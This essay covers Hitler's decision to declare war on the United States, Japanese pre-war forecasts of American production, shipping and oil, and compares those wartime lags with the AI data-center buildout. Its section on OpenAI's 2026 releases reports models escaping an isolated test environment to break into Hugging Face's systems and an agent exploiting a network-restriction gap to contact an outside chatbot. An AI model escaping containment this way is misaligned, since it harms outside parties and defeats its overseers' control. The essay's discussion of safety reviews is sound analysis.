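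By late November 1941 the timetable had failed. On 29 November Fritz Todt, the armaments minister, went to see Hitler with the industrialist Walter Rohland, who had just returned from the front impressed by the quantity and quality of Soviet tanks. In the account of the meeting in Schmider's *Hitler's Fatal Miscalculation*, Todt said that the enemy coalition, including Lend-Lease deliveries, was already producing armoured vehicles so fast that Germany had to negotiate peace. Hitler answered that there was almost no chance of a negotiated peace. General Friedrich Fromm, who was in charge of army equipment, had reached nearly the same conclusion as Todt a month earlier.

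Twelve days after that meeting, and four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Hitler declared war on the United States. He had no treaty obligation to do so, because the Tripartite Pact between Germany, Italy and Japan was defensive and Japan had been the attacker. On 29 November, Germany had not yet promised Japan anything beyond the pact.

Schmider surveys sixty years of attempts to explain this decision. Many historians have simply called it irrational. The others fall roughly into three camps.

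The oldest explanation for Hitler's declaration of war on the United States is despair. In 1965 Hillgruber argued that Hitler had accepted by mid-November 1941 that his method of quick victories had failed. On this view, the declaration was a gesture to hide that his enemies now controlled the course of the war.

Others put more weight on ignorance and ideology. In 1980 Gerhard Weinberg argued that the Germans chronically underestimated American strength, had long intended to fight the United States, and wanted to get Japan into the war against Britain. He later added that Hitler valued Japan's navy, then the third largest in the world, because German battleships took at least four years to build. Yeide's findings about poor intelligence support Weinberg's point about underestimation. Miskimon mentions Hitler's belief that Americans could do nothing quickly except make films and build cars.

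The third group sees the declaration of war on the United States as calculated. Eberhard Jäckel argued in 1981 that Hitler expected war with the United States very soon anyway, and wanted Japan to force the Americans to divide their forces between two oceans. Hillgruber came round to this view in 1987. Ian Kershaw stresses the undeclared naval war already under way in the Atlantic. Brendan Simms and Charlie Laderman, in *Hitler's American Gamble* (2021), also treat the declaration as a deliberate risk. Schmider calls it an opportunistic gamble that may have looked like an excellent bet at the time. Tooze describes the whole regime as taking high-risk gambles to break an Anglo-American dominance that it understood very well.

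A simple formula shows where these explanations disagree. Suppose that declaring war brings Germany a gain G, such as freedom to sink ships off the American coast and a firm alliance with Japan. American entry into the European war costs Germany C, and p is the chance that the United States would soon have entered anyway. Declaring war causes the cost only in the cases where America would otherwise have stayed out, so it makes sense when:

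G > (1 − p) × C

If p is 95 per cent, only a twentieth of the cost counts against the decision, compared with half if p is 50 per cent. On the ignorance explanation, Hitler greatly underestimated C. On the calculated-gamble explanation, he could have known C was very large and still declared war because he thought p was close to one. On the despair explanation, he was not comparing costs and gains at all.

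The warnings from Todt and Fromm are evidence against simple ignorance. Less than two weeks earlier, Hitler's own armaments minister had told him that Allied production had made the war unwinnable. Hitler may have dismissed the warning, so Weinberg's "chronic underestimation" still describes his judgement, but it can't be explained by a lack of information.

There is good evidence that Hitler thought p was high. American warships were escorting convoys in the western Atlantic and exchanging fire with German submarines. The former foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, testified at Nuremberg that Hitler had privately cited these clashes to justify the declaration of war, though Ribbentrop was defending himself. On 4 December the *Chicago Tribune* published details of the American army's secret Victory Program, including its date of July 1943 for major operations. A week later Hitler (1941),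 in *Hitler Announcement to the Reichstag Concerning the Declaration of War*, cited Roosevelt's plan to attack Germany by 1943. He was making propaganda, but the plan was real, and it gave him an American estimate that the United States would not be ready for major operations for another year and a half.

On 25 October Hitler told the Italian foreign minister that a later generation would have to deal with the problem of Europe and America, and he said something similar to the Bulgarian foreign minister on 27 November. These remarks are hard to reconcile with Jäckel's view that by November Hitler was resigned to an early American entry. They also fit poorly with the despair explanation, since the second conversation took place after the point at which Hillgruber thought Hitler had given up. Hitler may have meant a future struggle for world supremacy rather than American help for Britain in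 the current war. He was also talking to allies he wanted to reassure.

The idea that Hitler might choose the moment for war with America was not new. In December 1940 the American journalist William Shirer recorded that an officer of the German high command had asked him whether he had ever considered it. Germany also made real gains, as its submarines sank large numbers of ships in American waters from January to June 1942.

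Even so, the calculation is hard to defend. Schmider points out that neither Weinberg nor Jäckel explained why Hitler did not offer Japan vague support and wait. Japan had already given him the distraction he wanted without a German declaration of war. Simms and Laderman emphasize how uncertain the days after Pearl Harbor were. Congress had declared war only on Japan, many Americans wanted to concentrate on the Pacific, and Washington temporarily held back Lend-Lease shipments. If they are right, p was lower than Hitler believed, at least for the following months, when Germany most needed its enemies to be short of weapons.

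Ideology also influenced the estimates. The chapter *Hitler's Pre-War Assessment of the USA and Japan* records that in his early speeches Hitler shared the common view of the German right that Woodrow Wilson entered the First World War to rescue the Allies and American banks. In December 1941, within days of the declaration of war, he blamed the Jews for the new war, according to a record by the Nazi ideologue Alfred Rosenberg quoted in an essay on History News Network. The essay also links the widening of the war to the decision to murder the Jews of the whole continent. A man who believed that a Jewish conspiracy controlled American policy was bound to think that p was close to one, whatever Congress did.

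This evidence best fits the explanation that Hitler had heard the figures, thought he still had time, and gambled. For the gamble to succeed, Germany had to defeat the Soviet Union in 1942, before American forces could arrive in strength. Hitler had no better estimate of Soviet production for this second attempt than for the first.

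## What Japanese planners knew about American production

Japanese leaders understood the American economy much better than Hitler understood the Soviet one. In 1941 several official groups studied whether Japan could fight the United States, and most of those who did the calculations concluded that Japan could not sustain a long war.

The American advantage over Japan looked much larger in latent power than in fielded power. Wada's *Japanese Perspective of Total War* puts American steel output at ten times Japan's, and the GDP figures that Ono reprints in *Total War from the Economic Perspective* make the American economy 6.8 times as large in 1941. But the American military budget was only 2.1 times Japan's when the war began, according to Saito (2015) in *日米開戦の政治経済分析序説*, a study of the politics and economics of the decision to go to war. The Japanese navy estimated that the American fleet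 was only about 1.4 times as large as its own. Saito takes the low military ratio as a sign of how much industry the United States could still convert, though an admiral could also take it as a reason to act before that conversion happened.

### The army's economists

The most thorough study came from economists working for the army. After the Red Army beat Japanese forces at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border, in 1939, Colonel Hideo Iwakuro of the War Ministry wanted research on economic warfare in case Japan had to fight Britain and the United States. He assigned it to Jiro Akimaru, an army finance officer, whose group became known as the Akimaru unit.

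Makino's account of the unit's conclusions, *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論*, describes how Akimaru recruited economists from rival schools, along with young civil servants and researchers from the South Manchuria Railway. The central figure was Hiromi Arisawa, who was on leave from Tokyo Imperial University because the police had arrested him in a round-up of left-wing academics. Akimaru wanted to know the weakest point in each enemy's economy and how long Japan's own could hold out.

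The team studying Japan reported around the end of 1940 that the country could not supply a war twice the size of its war in China. In July 1941 Akimaru and the economist Tadao Takemura briefed the leaders of the War Ministry and the army general staff on Britain, the United States and Germany.

The main text on Britain and the United States was Arisawa's *英米合作經濟抗戰力調査* (1941), a survey of their combined economic strength in war. Makino prints its conclusions in *『英米合作経済抗戦力調査』（陸軍秋丸機関報告書）*. Britain could not support 4 million men under arms by itself and would fall $5.75 billion short in munitions. The United States could support 2.5 million men and a war costing $20 billion by using 60 per cent of the labour it could mobilize. A year to 18 months after the war began, it would also have $13.8 billion of munitions to spare, enough to cover the British shortfall and leave about $8 billion for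 other allies.

The date was a good forecast. On Harrison's fitted curve, American munitions output passed half its ceiling nine months after Pearl Harbor and 90 per cent after 23 months. Arisawa and his colleagues treated this delay as a weakness, because they judged a country's strength partly by how much of it was available immediately.

The other weakness they found was shipping. They estimated that British and American yards together could not build much more than 6 million gross tons of merchant ships in 1943. If the Axis sank more than 500,000 tons of British shipping a month, or 6 million a year, American aid would stop reaching Britain in useful amounts.

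The economists made their worst mistake in this calculation. They estimated American and British shipbuilding at 6 million tons a year by adding each country's best year after the First World War, about 4.1 million tons for the United States in 1919 and 2.1 million for Britain in 1920. Makino cites the economist Yoshitaro Wakimura's later criticism that they had overlooked welding and prefabrication. American yards alone built 12.5 million tons in 1943. German submarines sank about 6 million tons of Allied shipping in 1942, which was not enough even though it was close to the rate the economists had named.

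Arisawa said after the war that the army had burned the report because it was so unwelcome. Makino shows that this is very unlikely. Copies survived, the unit mentioned in other publications that it had distributed the report, and Arisawa himself seems to have cited it in 1944.

The army probably tolerated the report because readers could take different things from it. A careful reader would have concluded that attacking the United States was reckless. But the economists had also proposed a way to beat Britain, by cutting its sea routes and attacking its colonies. Takemura's companion report on Germany was also mixed. It put the peak of German economic strength in 1941, with a decline from 1942 unless Germany could start using Soviet labour and food within two or three months. It then recommended that Japan advance south to secure resources, which a general who already wanted war could take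 as support.

Takekatsu Endo, one of Akimaru's superiors, recalled that others had already settled the question of war and used the research only for tactics. He believed the scholars had sensed this and added hopeful conclusions to please the army.

### Two more warnings

Colonel Kikusaburo Okada, who ran the War Ministry's preparedness section, reached similar conclusions. Makino reports that in January 1941 Okada thought Japan could probably fight in the south for up to two years if it avoided war with the Soviet Union, but that a long war with Britain and America would be very dangerous. In March he estimated that Japan's material strength would fall to 75–80 per cent of its starting level in the first year of war and to 65–70 per cent in the second. When Hideki Tojo, the army minister, asked him again after the American oil embargo, Okada could give no confident judgement beyond two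 years.

The Total War Research Institute, a new government school, tested the question with a game. Its students were about three dozen promising officials, officers and company employees, mostly in their thirties. In the summer of 1941 they formed a mock cabinet and played through a war. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a history blog, says they concluded in late August that Japan would lose.

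An English translation of their minutes, partly the work of Akira Chiba, who played the foreign minister, survives as *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War* (1941). Code letters stand for the countries, but most are easy to recognize. In the exercise, the mock cabinet invaded what is evidently the Dutch East Indies in November 1941 and went to war with the United States in December. By March 1942, air raids on Tokyo had burned down 32,000 houses. In July the players could not agree whether to fight the Soviet Union as well, because the military wanted to double the supply plan and some ministers thought the country could not do it.

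The institute presented its findings to senior officials, according to Friar Musings' *October 1941* (2026). Participants later recalled Tojo replying that real wars did not follow desk exercises.

### The navy's two deadlines

On 19 July 1940, a month after France fell, Roosevelt signed a law to expand the US Navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese naval planners had long believed they needed a navy at least 70 per cent as strong as America's to defeat a US fleet crossing the Pacific. Historians usually give the ratios in the second column below as the planners' forecast.

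| Year | Japanese fleet as a percentage of the American | Ratio squared (%) | Ratio if half the American fleet is in the Atlantic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70 | 49 | 140 |
| 1942 | 65 | 42 | 130 |
| 1943 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 1944 | 30 | 9 | 60 |

The third column applies a rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. When every ship can fire at every enemy ship, a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger fleet fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. By this rule, Japan's relative strength would fall by more than four fifths in three years.

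The last column shows why late 1941 still looked promising. The United States had to guard two oceans, so Japan could expect to outnumber the American ships it actually faced. By 1944 Japan would be outnumbered even if half the American fleet stayed out of the Pacific.

Japan's dependence on imported oil set the other deadline. In 1940 it bought 77 per cent of its imported oil from the United States and 15 per cent from the Dutch East Indies (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024, *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*). Japan lost both sources after its troops entered southern Indochina in July 1941. Japanese officials calculated that the country's oil stocks would run out within two years.

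On 5 November Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the government's Planning Board, gave the emperor and his ministers a forecast for a war in which Japan captured the Indies.

| Million kilolitres of oil | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available at the start | 8.40 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| New supply | 0.85 | 2.60 | 5.30 |
| Of which from the Indies | 0.30 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Demand | 5.20 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
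| Set aside as a minimum reserve | 1.50 | – | – |
| Left at the end | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Without oil from the Indies, Japan would have used up its minimum reserve before the end of the second year. Even with that oil, its stocks would fall to within 150,000 kilolitres of the reserve, a margin of about 11 days of wartime demand. Each month of waiting under the embargo would reduce the stocks Japan had at the start.

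### When a closing window favours war

A worsening balance of power does not by itself make war sensible, because war is costly. Monteiro and Debs (2018) raise this objection to several older theories in *An Economic Theory of War*. They point out that military weakness harms a state's prospects in peace as well as in war, so a theory has to explain why a weak state would choose one over the other.

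A simple inequality shows what else leaders must believe. Fighting now is better than waiting if:

p₁V − C > q(p₂V − C) + (1 − q)S

- p₁ and p₂ are the chances of winning now and later.
- V is the value of winning.
- C is the cost of war, which is the same at either date.
- q is the chance that war will come later anyway.
- S is the value of the peace that follows if it does not.

If later war is certain, q is 1 and the condition becomes p₁ > p₂. The cost drops out because the country will bear it either way, so even a small chance of winning now is better than a smaller one later. If later war is unlikely, fighting now has to be better than peace, which makes the condition much harder to satisfy.

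Hitler's timetable depended on similar reasoning. Chiba's notes on the institute's game describe Japanese and American policies as ultimately irreconcilable, which puts q, the chance of war even if Japan held back, close to 1. But on 1 November, when finance minister Okinori Kaya asked Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval general staff, whether the American fleet would attack if Japan held back, Nagano put the chances at 50-50. He still wanted to fight immediately. With q at a half, his case for doing so depended heavily on S, the value of a peace without American oil or on American terms.

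### A plan to finish before American output arrived

Japan's government and military leaders adopted a plan for ending the war on 15 November 1941. They knew they could not defeat the United States directly. Wada explains that they meant to seize the resources of South-East Asia and make Japan self-sufficient, then defeat China and help Germany and Italy force Britain to surrender. They expected the United States would then lose the will to continue. Makino notes that the plan closely resembles the Akimaru unit's advice to attack Britain first.

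The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) reconstructed Japan's military assumptions from Japanese records and postwar interviews. Japanese leaders expected to take everything they needed within three or four months and to fortify a perimeter running from Burma through the Dutch East Indies and the Gilbert Islands to the Kuriles, north of Japan. They thought the United States could not take the offensive for 18 months to two years, and that a democracy would then compromise rather than accept heavy losses.

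The plan required Germany to succeed, but Japanese leaders did not coordinate it with Germany or Italy beforehand.

### What failed first

Japan completed its initial conquests in about four months, with lighter losses than it had expected. It then tried to extend its perimeter, which delayed fortification and led to the defeat at Midway in June 1942. American marines landed on Guadalcanal that August, only eight months after Pearl Harbor.

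The assumption that Japan would have time to fortify was therefore the first to fail, and it failed before American shipyards had much effect. The United States fought at Midway with carriers it had built before the war. The forecast for the main American offensive was much more accurate. The United States invaded the Gilberts with its new carriers in November 1943, just inside the two years.

The table shows how shipbuilding changed in the meantime. The merchant figures are from a standard series, in which American output for 1943 is slightly lower than Makino's figure.

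| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft carriers completed, United States | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Large aircraft carriers completed, Japan | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Merchant ships, United States (million gross tons) | 5.5 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Merchant ships, Japan (million gross tons) | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.70 |

American yards also completed nine light carriers in 1943. The two large carriers Japan completed in 1942 were converted liners. By the time its next five were ready, Japan had few trained pilots left to fly from them.

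Japanese merchant shipbuilding improved quickly after the government put the navy in charge of it in May 1942. Okazaki and Okubo describe how private yards then each concentrated on one or two standard designs and adopted welding and block construction, much as American yards had. Output rose more than sixfold in two years, but from a very low level.

In October 1941 the Japanese military forecast that Japan would lose 800,000 to 1 million tons of merchant shipping a year. Cargo ship losses in 1942 were close to the top of that range. But in the third quarter of 1943, after the US Navy had fixed its faulty torpedoes and begun using submarines in groups, they passed 600,000 tons, an annual rate of more than 2.4 million.

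Oil imports followed the same pattern. Japan received about 1.5 million kilolitres from the Indies in 1942 and 2.6 million in 1943, both more than Suzuki had forecast. In 1944, although it still held the oilfields, it received about 1.1 million, a quarter of his forecast for the third year.

Even so, better forecasts of shipping losses would not have saved the plan. It depended on the United States negotiating, and by late 1943 Germany was retreating in the east and American leaders had no reason to settle.

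### Why they chose war anyway

Some historians see the decision as a calculated risk. Suzuki argued on 5 November that early victories were likely and that Japan would do better to exploit them than to wait for its enemies to apply pressure. The naval ratios and oil stocks support this for the opening campaign. But leaders had barely calculated how the war would end. Nagano said it was impossible to plan beyond the second year. According to Friar Musings, Admiral Shigeru Fukudome had told a staff conference in October that Japan might have no merchant shipping capacity left by the third year.

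Another explanation is institutional deadlock. In *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, Moriyama describes a system in which the prime minister could not overrule the military and a single minister could bring down the cabinet. Officials avoided a cabinet collapse by writing policy papers that included both sides of an argument and put off the decision. Leaders who privately doubted that Japan could win often kept quiet in formal meetings.

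The meeting at Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe's home on 12 October 1941 fits this account. JACAR, Japan's online archive of historical records, lists five ministers who discussed whether to go to war. According to its summary, the navy opposed withdrawing from China, but this appears to be a mistake, since Tojo, the army minister, was the one who refused. The navy minister left the decision to Konoe, who resigned four days later.

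Deadlock explains why Japan could not accept the American demand to leave China, but explains less well why leaders who had put off so many decisions finally chose war. The embargo probably explains that choice, because waiting now used up oil.

Makino argues in his 2018 book on the economists and the war that Japan's leaders chose a gamble over a certain loss. If they did nothing, Japan would run short of oil and have to give in within two or three years. If they fought, they would probably suffer a much worse defeat, but there was a small chance that Germany would win and the United States would negotiate.

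Makino draws on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In one experiment, 92 per cent of people preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble's average loss was larger, at 3,200. He adds that groups without a strong leader often settle on riskier choices than their members would make alone. On this view, accurate warnings about American strength could make war more attractive, because they made the peaceful future look hopeless too.

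Makino's account fits some of the language in the records. In September, according to Konoe's memoirs, Nagano compared Japan to a patient whose only hope was a dangerous operation. The account also explains how leaders could believe the pessimistic studies and still go to war, which the idea of a calculated risk does not explain well.

The theory is hard to test, however, because what counts as a loss depends on the starting point. Leaving China meant giving up gains made since 1937, and a government that had not regarded those gains as its own might have considered withdrawal worthwhile. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, therefore applies the theory specifically to the army and examines the desires and emotions behind its view of the choice. This brings the explanation closer to Moriyama's, since the army could impose its starting point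 on others only because nobody could overrule it.

The loss from waiting was also less certain than Nagano made it sound. The Red Army counter-attacked outside Moscow two days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Waiting until spring would have used up several months of oil, but Japan's leaders would have learned that the quick German victory they were counting on had not happened.

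## Which wartime delays have counterparts in the AI buildout

Several writers cite American wartime mobilization as a precedent for the AI buildout, meaning the construction of data centers and the supply of chips and electricity for AI. Some use it to convey the scale of the spending, and others to argue for new government programmes.

### Who makes the comparison

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, forecast an "industrial mobilization" in which many trillions of dollars would go into chips, data centers and power before the end of the decade. He expected American electricity production to grow by tens of percent. He also described a race to build a "trillion-dollar cluster" of linked AI chips.

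The money has arrived roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts worldwide spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion for 2026, with the largest American technology companies spending about $670 billion. Three more years at that rate would bring the total to about $4 trillion. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his essay's predictions, Dubach credits him with seeing early that electricity would hold the buildout back more than chips would. Data centers' use of grid power grew by 22 per cent in 2025, a much smaller change than growth of tens of per cent in national electricity production would be.

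Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the buildout one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history. The American companies are spending about 2 per cent of GDP on it. American military spending was 1 per cent of GDP in 1939 and 11 per cent in 1941, so by this measure the buildout falls between the two. No government has yet shut down an industry to make room for it, as the War Production Board did with car manufacturing.

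Their main argument is about speed. For each of ten countries, they modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center, which would use about a tenth of a typical nuclear power station's output. A one-year delay would cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, $441 million. They want democracies to shorten the wait for power and combine their supply chains so that most of the buildout happens in democratic countries, but they do not argue for speeding up the buildout as a whole.

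In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and the defence scholar Benjamin Jensen point out that in under two years the Army built and guarded the secret cities where scientists developed the atomic bomb. They want the Army to help build and protect data centers, perhaps with short surges of reserve engineers, and to train its soldiers to use AI. They concede that AI developers already know the basic methods and need a large network of firms more than a secluded laboratory. This weakens the comparison, because the Manhattan Project made a handful of bombs for one customer. Aircraft and tank production are closer precedents for a technology that many organizations will use.

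Benson Pham makes the most detailed institutional proposal in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. He calls for a National AGI Consortium that would coordinate energy permits and grid connections, fund shared research and keep government procurement competitive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of mental work. Pham models the consortium on the War Production Board, the military research agency DARPA, and SEMATECH, a 1980s chip consortium that the government and 14 companies funded jointly.

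The War Production Board is the weakest of these precedents. Pham calls the wartime partnership "ruthlessly efficient", but the first source in his notes, Gropman, found the mobilization slower and more wasteful than its reputation suggests. Most of the proposed rules, including matched funding and a ban on selling products, come from SEMATECH. The board could compel a firm to accept a war order, but the consortium would have no obvious way to compel a county or an electricity company to act.

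### The stages side by side

Each stage of wartime conversion has at least a rough counterpart in AI. The table's figures for power, data centers and equipment come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and its cost trend comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI.

| Stage | Wartime example | AI counterpart | Recent figure |
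|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Seven months from the order for deep cuts to the last civilian car | Permits and grid connections | 30 months (median) to approve a new American power source |
| Plant | 26 months from groundbreaking at Willow Run to 190 bombers a month | Data centers | 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States |
| Tools and materials | Shortages of machine tools, copper and aluminium | Chips, transformers and gas turbines | Over two years' wait for a large transformer |
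| Experience | About 20 per cent less labour with each doubling of aircraft output | Engineering practice | 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed test score |
| Fielding | 19 months between half of peak munitions output and half of divisions overseas | Safety review and adoption | 11-day halt to training of OpenAI's most capable models |

### Permission to build

The wartime argument over cars took place inside the federal government, and the president could settle it. Nobody has comparable authority over American electricity. Adding power for a large data center can involve several utilities, regional grid operators, regulators, landowners and local governments.

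New power sources also take much longer to connect than they used to. A typical project in 2024 needed 35 months after approval to begin commercial operation, compared with 11 months for projects finished in 2007. Phillips-Robins and colleagues blame this partly on a queue that was created when power stations were fewer and larger, and that now has to handle many small solar and wind projects.

Central authority seems to save less time than one might expect. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can order state-owned utilities to prioritize AI, yet a data center there takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, only two months less than in the United States. In Germany, it takes 42 months. American companies keep up largely by generating their own power on site, usually with gas turbines, which can save a year or more. According to the paper, American timelines would be closer to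 Germany's without this option.

These estimates are rough medians that leave out early land permits, and the Emirati figure ignores the war with Iran. Still, they resemble the American experience in 1942, when output rose fastest before any agency had undisputed control. Companies that have money and can bypass the queue can move quickly even where government is slow.

Governments also have some authority over what happens after construction. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer because of security concerns. Wartime agencies often delayed weapons by accident, but they were nearly always trying to speed them up. An AI policy may deliberately speed up construction while delaying the release of models.

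### Buildings, equipment and chips

An American data center typically takes 24 months to build. Willow Run, which took 26 months to reach large-scale output, is a better wartime comparison than Chrysler, which delivered its first tank eight months after signing a contract. A factory's first tank had little military value, while chips can do useful work soon after they have electricity and software. The fastest data center projects take much less than 24 months. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, switched on its first 147 megawatts in 13 months.

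Companies are also paying extra to save time, much as the Planning Committee advised doing with machine tools in 1942. On-site gas power usually costs more than grid power, and most operators plan to switch to the grid later.

The equipment shortage is harder to get around. The wait for a large power transformer was about a year before the Covid-19 pandemic. It now averages more than two years in North America and can reach five. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, says it has sold everything it can make through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the wait for large turbines at two to three years or more, and Dubach reports waits of up to six years for the heaviest models.

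American toolmakers faced similar demand and raised their shipments more than sixfold between 1939 and 1942. Transformer makers have not expanded nearly as fast. They build large units to order and lack skilled workers. Their industry is also cyclical, so a company that expands now could be left with idle plants after the boom. Arms manufacturers had the same fear in 1940, and the Defense Plant Corporation overcame it by shifting the risk to the government.

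This suggests that a wartime-style guarantee would do more good for transformers than for data centers. The big technology companies are already willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars of private money on data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues likewise advise governments to encourage production of scarce electrical equipment rather than subsidize data centers.

Chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 per cent of a data center's capital cost, and their supply depends on a few companies, including the designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML. Operators keep chips and servers for three to six years, whereas the Red Army's tanks lasted about 11 months. Under the formula applied to Soviet tanks, the stock settles at yearly supply times average life, so a steady supply of chips would build up to three to six years' deliveries. A country that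 buys chips early therefore keeps much more of its advantage than one that built tanks early, although each new generation of chips makes the old ones less valuable.

### What a 13-fold fall in cost means

Roodman and Bye measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Across all the tests, the cost of a fixed score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

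Over 2.4 years, the rise time of American war production, this trend would make a fixed score cheaper by a factor of:

13^2.4 ≈ 470

That is a roughly 500-fold fall in cost. At Wright's learning rate of 20 per cent, an aircraft plant would have to double its cumulative output almost 28 times to match it, going from its first aircraft to about its 200 millionth.

The factor varies a lot with the kind of test. The trend is 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Over 2.4 years, the slowest of these rates gives a factor of about 110 and the fastest about 1,200. The factor depends even more on how long ago a level of performance was first reached. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Starting from that later rate, the cost would fall at most 41-fold over 2.4 years, and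 less if the slowdown continued.

The calculation also leaves out everything a user pays for besides the model. Suppose a task costs $10, half for AI and half for a person who checks the result. If the AI becomes 500 times cheaper, the task still costs $5.01. To reduce that much further, someone has to make the checking cheaper or decide it is no longer necessary.

A model whose score stays the same can also lose its advantage over time, just as a 1940 fighter aircraft would have been a poor match for a 1943 one even at a tiny fraction of its original price. Rivals get the same performance just as cheaply at about the same time, and the leading companies spend their savings on more capable models, which is one reason total spending keeps rising.

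Market prices may overstate how fast the technology itself is improving. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Investors may also be covering part of the cost of running the models. The trend tracks cost over time, so it has the problem Nordhaus found in learning curves and cannot show how much of the fall came from experience. Cheaper computing explains only a small part of the fall, since by the same study's measure AI prices have fallen six times as fast as computing prices.

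A trend tied to dates is still more useful to a forecaster than Wright's formula, which gives no dates. A planner can use the trend to estimate what today's best performance will cost in 2028, but not to predict when an electrical transformer will arrive.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The United States began rearming with idle factories and millions of people out of work, but the AI buildout has little slack in what it needs most. The grid has little spare capacity in many places, and turbine and transformer makers have full order books. The buildout resembles the mobilization of 1940 in its share of GDP, but its supply constraints are more like those of late 1942, when copper and aluminium were short.

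Computing capacity is much easier to redirect than a car plant was. By loading different software, an operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and work on a research problem in the afternoon. OpenAI, for instance, had 10,000 AI agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

A government that needed AI in an emergency could therefore get a large amount of usable power from chips already in place, if it had the authority and the companies cooperated. In the car industry, it took about seven months of argument and then about five months of conversion before nearly all of the industry was on defence work. With AI, the conversion itself could take only days, so nearly all of the conversion lag, from the first order to the new use, would be argument. The companies would have reason to argue, because customers'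 payments help pay for the next data center.

AI developers avoid another wartime delay because they can copy a trained model. An American division took a year to train, and training one did nothing to prepare the next, whereas a trained model needs only more chips to run as thousands of copies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon be running if they use cheap models. A developer can also give an improved model to every user at once, while Liberty shipyards picked up only a small part of what other yards had learned.

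Copies of a model share its faults as well as its skills, so a dangerous behavior appears wherever the model is running, whereas a badly trained division was a problem for only one part of the front. This makes testing before release more valuable, but it also means one bad test result can delay every copy.

### OpenAI's delayed releases

That happened to OpenAI in 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused part of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the pause, early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the company's highest risk level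 for hacking. By September the company had concluded that Astra did reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. That level requires stronger safeguards.

On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. During that pause it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

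OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, sets out the process that a model now goes through. The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes its stages in detail:

1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model without internet access and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.
2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, company messages and source code.
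3. In external deployment, customers get the model, and OpenAI also investigates misuse after the event.

A safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

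This is a fielding lag, but a short one so far. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the next version of the withheld model followed within about two months. By comparison, American ground forces lagged munitions output by 19 months.

OpenAI had a working model that it judged unsafe to use without better safeguards. The closest wartime parallel is the American decision to suspend deep bombing raids on Germany until long-range escort fighters were ready. Producing more bombers or more copies of the model would not have helped.

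A company or government could also skip the review in an emergency, as the Red Army did when it sent tanks straight from the factory into battle at Stalingrad. The July escape shows what could go wrong. An unreliable model with access to networks can damage outsiders as well as its owner, whereas a tank with an untrained crew mostly endangered the crew.

The public release date can also be misleading. Under OpenAI's process, employees may already be using a model in their daily work while customers wait for it. The developer can therefore use the model at the second stage, and a delay at the third need not slow its own research.

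### Whether organizations set the pace

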